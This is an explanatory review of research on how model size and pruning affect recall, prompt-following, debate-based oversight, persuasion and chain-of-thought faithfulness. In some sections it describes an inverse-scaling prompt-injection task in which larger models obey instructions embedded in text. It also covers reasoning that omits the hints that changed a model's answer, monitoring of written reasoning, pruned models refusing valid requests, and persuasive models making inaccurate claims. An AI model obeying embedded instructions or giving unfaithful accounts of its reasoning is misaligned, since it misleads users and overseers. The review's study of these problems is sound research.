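In the function task, the model sees lists of four whole numbers, each with a label set by a hidden rule, and must label a new list. Every test uses a new rule, so stored facts cannot help. To check that the task was not too easy, the researchers lengthened the lists to eight numbers for one kind of rule, and the models still tolerated heavy pruning. With 16 numbers, even the unpruned models performed close to chance.

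The open-book results help to rule out poor instruction-following as the cause of the lost recall. Open-book and closed-book questions both came with one worked example and required an exact match. By the time the models had lost 40% of their weights, their closed-book scores had fallen by more than 5%, but they still answered open-book TriviaQA questions almost as well as before. They could therefore still produce answers in the required form.

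The 70% limit for contradicting text is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues take it as further evidence that pruned models can still extract information from a passage. But pruning also weakens any memory that conflicts with the passage, which makes the false answer easier to give, so a model could become worse at reading and still keep its score. Pruning even raised the 30-billion-parameter OPT model's score on this task by 9.7%. The function task is better evidence because it involves no conflicting memory.

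The limits depend on the method and the model. With Wanda, a simpler method that does not adjust the remaining weights, the limits were 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% for the open-book version and 50% for the simplest kind of rule. For two versions of Pythia 12B pruned with SparseGPT, they were 20%, 30% and 50%. Recall failed first in both cases, but the closed-book and open-book limits differed by only 10 percentage points, the same as the gap between the pruning levels tested.

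Jin and colleagues then compared OPT models that Meta had trained separately on the same number of tokens. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, whereas a model with 6.7 billion stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy on open-book questions. These results fit the pattern from pruning. However, they do not support the abstract's statement that a reduction of more than 30% harms recall under either method, because the first smaller model tested was already 57% smaller than the largest.

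The researchers suggest that the parameters needed for facts grow with the number of facts, while a model can use one general procedure to learn many tasks from a prompt. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the experiments on invented biographies, in which storage grew in proportion to model size. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports a similar result from a different way of altering weights, based on how sensitive a model's loss is to changes in them. Models kept 93 to 99% of their original score on open-book questions and 74 to 86% on closed-book ones. They kept only 66 to 74% on arithmetic-heavy mathematics, so recall is not the only ability that depends on easily damaged weights.

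### What pruning does to instruction-following

Jin and colleagues gave base models an example of the required format. Matching an example is much less demanding than following a new written instruction. Later experiments suggest that pruning can badly damage instruction-following in tuned models.

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) describes pruning that makes the layers of Llama 3.2 1B narrower. Moderate pruning raised the base model's score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, by 3.3 points, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's score by 22.7 points. Both versions ended up at 13.7%, so pruning removed the advantage that tuning had given. The base model's instruction-following looks robust, as the title suggests, mainly because its score was already so low.

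*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) separates wrong answers to mathematics problems from replies that are repetitive, incoherent or unrelated to the question. These non-answers rose from 0.3% of all replies before pruning to 27% with half the weights removed. The rate was 51% when general text guided the choice of weights to remove and 10% when text from the test's own domain did. On IFEval, failures rose to between 50% and 70% with either kind of text. Without a control like Jin and colleagues' open-book questions, a fall in a pruned model's quiz score could therefore come from a failure to answer at all.

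The ability to use information in the prompt does not always survive pruning either. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four models that turn requests into commands for household devices, then fine-tuned them on the task. The performance of dense models fell sharply after only a little pruning, while mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more. The models lost details, such as the right device or setting, before they lost the general purpose of a request. Some heavily pruned dense models also began to refuse requests they should have carried out. Pruning may have harmed this task more than finding a single answer in a passage because the task requires several details to be right at once.

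### When a supplied text doesn't help

Small models can also fail to use a supplied text without any pruning. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first asked each model questions without a passage and sorted them by whether the model already knew the answer. Pandey then added a passage that contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the passage for three Qwen2.5 models:

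| Questions | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model did not know the answer | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Model knew the answer | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Supplying the facts appears to have barely helped these models, and to have made them get wrong about half of the questions they could already answer. If so, open-book tests would not equalise knowledge among small models.

The passages are a serious weakness, however, because each one only had to contain the answer as a string. If the answer is "1962", a passage about an unrelated event in that year would qualify. Pandey's collection held only about 2% of Wikipedia, yet it contained a qualifying passage for 76% of the questions. The better of two search programs put one among its top five results for only 16%. Many of the passages probably mentioned the answer without supporting it, and refusing to answer was reasonable in those cases. Refusals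 made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures. Leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed accuracy by at most one point, but this check would not help if most of the passages were unsuitable. Exact-match grading also lowered the scores, and more lenient grading would raise the largest model's from 14.6% to about 21%.

Good instruction-following could explain some of the lost answers. The usual prompt told models to answer from the context, so a model that followed it might abandon a correct answer that the passage did not support. Pandey tested this with the 3-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, using passages found by a search program. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge if the passage did not help raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without a passage. Instruction-following therefore explains little of the loss in that model,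 and the passage may have distracted it instead.

Every model in *ListQA* did much better when given the actual source page, so small models can use a good source. But an open-book score also depends on how well a model reads the source and ignores irrelevant material.

In open-book questions about real facts, a model can also ignore the passage and answer from memory. *SynthWorlds* (2025) avoids this problem with matching documents and tasks about a real world and an invented one. The reasoning is equally difficult in both, so the gap between a model's real-world and invented-world scores measures the advantage of stored knowledge. Giving models the relevant texts improved their scores in both worlds, but the real-world advantage remained. Supplying a text therefore doesn't fully equalise knowledge between models unless its facts are new to all of them.

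### Worked examples with swapped labels

When the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the answer shows which had more influence. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google gave models worked examples with swapped labels, the method Krishna Kumar later used. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the new rule perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored the examples would keep its usual score.

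The accuracy of small models changed little and rarely fell below the 50% expected from guessing, while that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The researchers conclude that the ability to override the ordinary meaning of a label emerges with size. Part of this argument is circular, because they classed the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters as "small" on the grounds that its accuracy never fell clearly below chance. The PaLM models are better evidence, since those with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters shared the same training data and procedure. They showed a similar trend, with a lowest score of 31%.

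Instruction tuning made this behaviour less common. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of PaLM, never fell clearly below chance with swapped labels, although it was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels. The prompts contained only inputs and outputs, with no instruction to reverse the labels, so it is unclear whether keeping the ordinary labels was a mistake. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) later tested LLaMA and Falcon models and found that they usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones. Examples can therefore shift a model away from what it learned in training without fully replacing that knowledge.

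### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners from 99 submissions. Three of the winning tasks gave models an instruction that conflicts with familiar text:

| Task | Example | Familiar answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains the misspelling "prios" | priors | prios |
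| Memo Trap | End the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | fonder | heavy |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462 and give its first digit | 3 | 4 |

The program compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers. On Memo Trap, most series of models got steadily worse as training compute increased, and GPT-4 scored below chance. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in two series with extra training to follow instructions or give better-rated answers. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. These prompts state what to do, so a wrong answer is a failure to follow instructions, unlike most failures with swapped labels. Memo Trap has a small flaw, because a model could begin with "fonder" and still end the sentence with "heavy".

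Performance declined similarly on a fourth task, Prompt Injection, but for almost the opposite reason. The task told models to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Small models could not do this. Models with more training compute could, but those with still more began to follow those instructions. They had become better at recognising instructions but still could not reliably tell which ones to follow.

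The contest shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are, because the organisers were looking for them. The trends also depended on the models and prompts. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that six of the 11 tasks became U-shaped, with scores falling and then rising again as model size increased. Adding one worked example to the prompt made every task either U-shaped or flat. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and found that longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, although Claude's score on Memo Trap fell with extended reasoning. That experiment varied the length of reasoning, so it does not show whether larger models still do worse.

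### False statements without an instruction

Other experiments state something false and then ask a question, without telling the model to treat the statement as true. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". They measured the effect on the wrong word's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability:

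change = logit with the statement − logit without it

Kukreja and colleagues tested seven Cerebras-GPT base models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the boost to the wrong word fell from 9.69 to 2.30. When the text before the sentence was a random word, such as "Calculator", the boost to that word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia models showed the same two trends. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at copying from the prompt and also better at filtering out statements that conflict with what they have stored. A random word doesn't conflict with anything stored, so only the copying affects the result. If they are right, how often a model follows its prompt depends on the balance between these two tendencies, and we should not expect a single trend with size.

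Models that accept images can show the same resistance to false statements. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's answer to a question about an image, then asked again after giving it another image with a false description. One description might call the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B kept its original answer 67% of the time and switched to the false one 30%. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models, up to 72 billion parameters, generally kept their original answers more often. Comparing each model with its own earlier answer is a good safeguard, but it counts a lucky guess the same as a fact the model knows well.

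Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, counted only facts that each model already knew. They took 3,462 facts and wrote a false alternative to each in 19 styles, including plain assertion, hearsay and sarcasm. After a claim that London is the capital of France, they asked whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. A model followed the claim if it answered yes to London and no to Paris, and relied on memory if it gave the opposite answers:

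context-following rate = answers that follow the claim / (answers that follow the claim + answers from memory)

This rate fell with size in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, but stayed high and fairly stable in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Tuned models usually followed the claims less often than base models did, although the tuned Qwen3 8B followed them 18.1 percentage points more often than its base model. Claims phrased like "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average, while those phrased like "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were less persuasive.

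### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what the prompt asks for and in whether they allow for what each model knows:

| Experiment | What the prompt does | Larger models follow it | Allows for what each model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Implies a new rule through examples | More | No |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Gives an instruction | Less, with later reversals | No |
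| Statements before a sentence | Asserts something false | Less | No |
| False image descriptions | Asserts something false | Less in Qwen2.5-VL | Partly |
| Stated beliefs | Asserts something false | Less in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, about the same in Qwen3 | Yes |

Telling a model something false is different from instructing it to give a false answer. A model that replies "Paris" after a user says that London is the capital of France hasn't failed to follow an instruction. A model told to answer only from a false passage, however, should give the passage's answer. Even "Remember that London is the capital of France" doesn't specify how to answer a later question. Larger models can therefore become better at following instructions and also less likely to accept false claims. The Qwen3.5 results on deliberately choosing a wrong option fit the first part of this account and the results on stated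 beliefs fit the second, but no one has tested both in the same models.

The Inverse Scaling Prize is a partial exception, because larger models did worse when told directly what to do. Most of those models had no instruction tuning, and some trends reversed at larger sizes. The results may therefore differ from Qwen3.5's because of training and scale, though the tasks also differ.

A larger model also stores more facts for a prompt to contradict. Suppose two models accept a false claim 70% of the time when they store the true fact and 95% of the time when they don't. If the small model stores 30% of the facts and the large one stores 80%, the small model will accept 87.5% of the claims and the large one 75%. The larger model will seem to resist false claims better, although the two models differ only in how many facts they store. Researchers should therefore count only items that contradict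 a fact the model stores, as Du and colleagues did.

Even that is not a complete control, because training fixes some facts in a model more firmly than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses popularity to estimate how firmly a fact is fixed. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of popularity cut the odds of following a contradicting text by 31 to 40%. A Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time for the least certain facts and 53.8% of the time for the most certain. The same fact may be fixed more firmly in a large model than in a small one, and Du and colleagues speculate that this explains their results.

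Their filter also leaves each model with a different set of facts, the same problem as in Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment. A larger model's set should include more obscure facts, which are easier to override. This difference should make larger models follow false claims more, so it cannot explain why the larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed them less. Researchers can avoid the problem by using tasks that require no stored knowledge. In *Task Matters* (2025), this was the only type of task on which contradicting a model's memory did not lower its scores.

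### Removing a subject from the training text

Filtering a subject out of the training text lets researchers compare models of the same size that know different amounts about it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without such a filter, which was meant to build safeguards into models whose weights anyone can download. The baseline was trained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text. For another model, a filter based on a list of blocked terms removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. Other versions used weaker filters or filtered only one stage.

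This design holds the parameter count fixed, unlike a comparison between sizes, and it doesn't damage a finished model the way pruning does. A lower score on the missing subject therefore cannot come from having fewer parameters. By applying the same filter at several sizes, a researcher could also compare an unfiltered small model with a large model that stores no more knowledge about the subject.

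However, filtering removes whole documents, including anything else a model could have learned from them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show why this matters in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first trained two copies of a small model differently. One copy's training data presented facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while the other's also presented them in four other forms, including questions. They then trained both copies identically on the capitals of invented countries, written only as statements.

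Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new countries tested. When the request was "- Capital of X:", the first copy answered none correctly and the second answered 97.7%. Changing the first copy's internal state just before the answer raised its score from 0% to 96.3%, which shows that it had stored the facts. The preparatory training had mainly taught the second copy how to respond to different kinds of request. Preparation with wrong capitals still raised the score on "- Capital of X:" to 63.9%, and preparation with currencies raised it to 90.0%.

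A filter that removes many quizzes or question-and-answer pages could make a model worse at answering questions as well as less knowledgeable. Researchers can check for this by testing models trained with and without the filter on the same kinds of question about other subjects, and by comparing their IFEval scores after identical instruction tuning. If the models score the same on both tests and differ only on the filtered subject, missing facts are the most likely cause of the gap.

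## Three findings about model size re-examined: debate, persuasion and stated reasoning

AI safety researchers cannot yet test how people would supervise an AI far more capable than they are, so they often compare weaker models with stronger ones. In debate experiments, they can now control for what the judge already knows, but they have not separated the judge's other weaknesses from one another. Much of larger models' advantage in persuasion may come from the smallest models failing to write a usable message. A well-known finding that larger models describe their own reasoning less faithfully relies on a measure that depends heavily on the models' accuracy on the task.

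### Hiding a text or choosing a weaker judge

In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge chooses between them. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, people could use debate to supervise models that know more than the people do. To test this, researchers need a judge who is worse at answering the questions than the debaters are, and they have arranged this in two ways.

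One way to give debaters more knowledge than the judge is to hide a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though they could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The debaters and judges in this comparison were all people from the same group of 19, so the judges were not systematically worse at reasoning or at following the rules, and differed from the debaters almost entirely in what they knew.

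Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that such a gap is artificial. An AI more capable than people would probably also be better at mathematics, logic and creative work, and giving people a document could not remove that advantage. In their own tests with an article hidden from the judge, every judge did best when it was given the article.

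They therefore also used weaker models as judges, on questions with no hidden text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone:

| Judge | Effect of debate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

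Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Only the results for the other two judges are informative, and debate helped those judges a little or not at all.

A weaker judge is usually worse at everything, from recalling facts to following the judging instructions. Kenton and colleagues add that developers mostly tune models to answer questions, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. Their judges rarely gave invalid replies, so they could at least follow the required format. Adding six worked examples to the prompt did not significantly help. This is slight evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation, although examples are a much weaker remedy than training.

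A judge that cannot evaluate arguments may also look hard to persuade, so resistance to persuasion is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models deciding legal questions, suggests why. A model that reads arguments for only one side can change its answer without evaluating them. If it reads both sides, it has to work out which is stronger, and a model that can't do this should find them about equally convincing.

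### What judges believed before the debate

A judge that gets the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore had each judge choose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and black-hole imaging.

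The accuracy of 92 human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). They were in one of the study's five conditions, which together produced 507 human judgments. Among 80 people who took part in a consultancy instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise after debate is less impressive than it looks, because these people started below the 50% expected from guessing. Tossing a coin after reading the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. With only 92 people, the final 57.6% is also not reliably above chance.

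The individual changes of mind are stronger evidence. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched, compared with 4 of the 38 (11%) who started with the right one. Random guessing would have made both groups switch about equally often, so the debates seem to have moved people towards the truth.

Results for the model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
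|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma 3 4B's loss are statistically significant. The contrast between models and people in the paper's title is hard to interpret because the models already answered most of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2 could gain at most 15 points, while the human judges could gain almost 59. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models had little room to improve.

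To leave more room for the debate to change accuracy, they prompted models to hold a general belief that was true in half the trials and false in the other half. Average accuracy before the debate fell to around 50%. Among judges given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

This removed much of the models' head start but made instruction-following another possible explanation for the results. The prompt told the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have failed to recognize how strong the arguments were, or given more weight to the first part of its instructions. Carro and colleagues say that some of the mixed results could reflect this conflict rather than real changes of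 belief.

The fall in Gemma's accuracy also has several possible causes. The model may have been unable to evaluate the arguments, or it may have lost track of a six-speech transcript. A judge that always sided with the first debater would also score about 50%, because each debate appeared in both orders. Carro and colleagues chose their weaker judges by general benchmark results and did not vary one ability at a time. Measuring accuracy beforehand shows that a gain after debate did not come from prior knowledge, but not why a weak judge fails to gain.

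### Whether the judge checks the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at the judge's behaviour. In its debates, a model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In the comparison condition, there is no critic and the proposer defends its solution. Because the judge sees the whole problem in both conditions, hidden information cannot explain the results, and stored facts probably matter less than on a quiz.

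They measured separately whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through the problem instead of summarising what each side had said. The table shows how often judges checked the critic's claims when they reached a correct verdict. The gain is in points of macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

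| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

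The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it classified solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often with a critic than without one. Inability to check is not a good explanation for this in gpt-oss 20B, which usually checked when it had no critic.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters. A judge would have lost nothing by ignoring an unhelpful critic, and might still have improved by only summarising a good one. Elasky and colleagues also say that their five pairings don't separate these conditions from broader differences in capability.

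How well a judge could solve the problems did not predict whether it would benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic problems by itself and gained 14 points, while Qwen3 4B solved 52.0% of the programming problems and gained nothing. The logic problems were much harder, though, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

About half of the apparent benefit for the first pairing depended on how the researchers had worded the judge's task. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

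### Persuasive messages from models with the same tuning

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's general capability and its success at changing people's opinions. Whether future models will be much more persuasive depends partly on what causes that correlation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of model size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They fine-tuned 22 open base models, from five families and with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and responses. They also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as released. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US political issues. Almost 26,000 American adults then took part in a randomised experiment,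 in which most read one message before giving their opinion and a control group read none.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). A curve that flattened more sharply than this fit the data best. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Qwen1.5 7B was not significantly less persuasive than either commercial model.

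To find out why larger models did better, the researchers gave each message one point each for using mostly correct English, staying on the issue and arguing the assigned side. They called the total "task completion". Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had an estimated effect of about zero, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size no longer had a statistically significant effect. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and emotional and moral language did not significantly predict persuasiveness.

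Suppose any message that completes the task moves opinion by 8 points and any other message has no effect. A smaller model that completes the task 40% of the time would average 3.2 points, and a larger model that always completes it would average 8. The larger model would seem two and a half times as persuasive, even though the two models' messages were equally persuasive whenever they completed the task.

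*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, stated that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. The published version says only that task completion may mediate the advantage, which describes the evidence better. The researchers had not planned this analysis. They also did not assign task completion at random, so something else that improves with size, such as the quality of the arguments, could have produced the same pattern. Size and task completion rose together across just 24 models, so a non-significant effect of size after adjusting for task completion does not mean that size has no effect.

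The 22 open models were all tuned identically, so their developers' post-training can't explain the trend among them, although the small models may have learned less from the identical tuning. Task completion also measures more than instruction-following, because a model can lose points for incoherent English. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a narrower test of instruction-following, in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive when told to.

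Comparing only messages that earned all three points would test more directly whether task completion explains why larger models are more persuasive. If they were still more persuasive on the same issues, task completion could not be the whole reason. Knowledge could also be part of the advantage, and the published analysis does not rule this out because it did not include a count of the facts in each message.

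### Conversations and the number of claims

The group did count factual claims in its next study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They measured scale by pre-training computation. By that measure, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 32B are almost the same scale, because Llama's developer trained the smaller model on nearly four times as much text.

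Among open models with identical conversational tuning, a tenfold increase in computation increased persuasion by 1.83 percentage points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models tuned by their developers, the estimate was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. Differences in tuning could therefore hide or mimic an effect of size among commercial models.

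Models were more persuasive when they made more claims that someone could check. Across the eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The strategy of presenting facts and evidence produced the most claims and was the most persuasive. Overall, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

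The number of claims a model makes does not measure its stored knowledge, so this finding may not mean that larger models persuade people because they know more. A model can also make more claims by following a request for evidence, writing more, or making things up. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. After allowing for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false claims made a model more persuasive. Their results therefore suggest that the amount of information affects persuasion, whether or not the information is accurate.

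*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides further evidence. Limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to the level of the human experts, and human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. Limiting output tests the role of claims more directly than a correlation does, but it also limits everything else the AI can say. Neither study compares large and small models that make the same number of claims, so it is still unknown how much of the remaining effect of scale comes from knowledge.

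### Whether written reasoning reflects the answer

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. People who monitor AI systems by reading this reasoning depend on it being faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., Anthropic, 2023) reported that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks tested.

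"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" compared models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters by asking them the same multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning. It measured how often the answers stayed the same, arguing that a model probably isn't relying on its reasoning if the reasoning rarely changes its answer. By this measure, a model with 13 billion parameters was more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

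The measure depends on accuracy as a matter of arithmetic. If a₀ is the share of questions a model answers correctly without reasoning and a₁ the share it answers correctly with reasoning, then:

a₀ + a₁ − 1 ≤ share of unchanged answers ≤ 1 − |a₁ − a₀|

If reasoning raises a medium-sized model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, at least 30% of its answers must change. If it raises a large model's accuracy from 90% to 95%, at most 15% can change. The large model will look less faithful even if both models use their written reasoning in the same way. A very small model can also look unfaithful, because if it always chooses option A, none of its answers will change.

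Bentham, Stringham and Marasović tested the finding on three other model families in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). Under some conditions they reproduced the pattern in which medium-sized models looked most faithful. They then adjusted the measure for each model's preference for particular answer positions, which they estimated by shuffling the options. After this adjustment, the small models looked much more faithful. The adjusted measure was closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, which led them to doubt that it measures faithfulness.

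Their adjustment corrects for the preference for particular options but not for differences in knowledge or skill. A strong relation with accuracy also does not prove that Lanham and colleagues were wrong. A model that can answer without reasoning may write its reasoning as an afterthought, or it may be able to reach the same answer with or without written steps and use them when it has them. Comparing final answers cannot distinguish these cases.

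Lanham and colleagues also ran tests that come closer, such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Even these depend partly on ability, because a model that can already answer the question correctly may detect the mistake and disregard it.

Later work has mostly used different measures. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Because this method counts only changed answers, a model cannot be scored as unfaithful just for answering correctly both with and without the hint. The method also gave lower faithfulness on harder questions, whereas Lanham and colleagues' measure tends to give higher faithfulness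 when a model needs its reasoning. The two models came from different developers, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to holding ability constant in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They measured how well someone reading a model's reasoning could predict properties of its behaviour. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. Ability is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the comparison does not isolate size, because longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

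Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason in writing when told to give only the final answer, which would also be a problem for anyone repeating the original comparison. If a model does this in the condition meant to have no reasoning, its answers in the two conditions will agree more often, and it will look unfaithful because it failed to follow the instruction. Lanham and colleagues avoided this by having the model complete a sentence with the letter of an option, which left no room for written reasoning.
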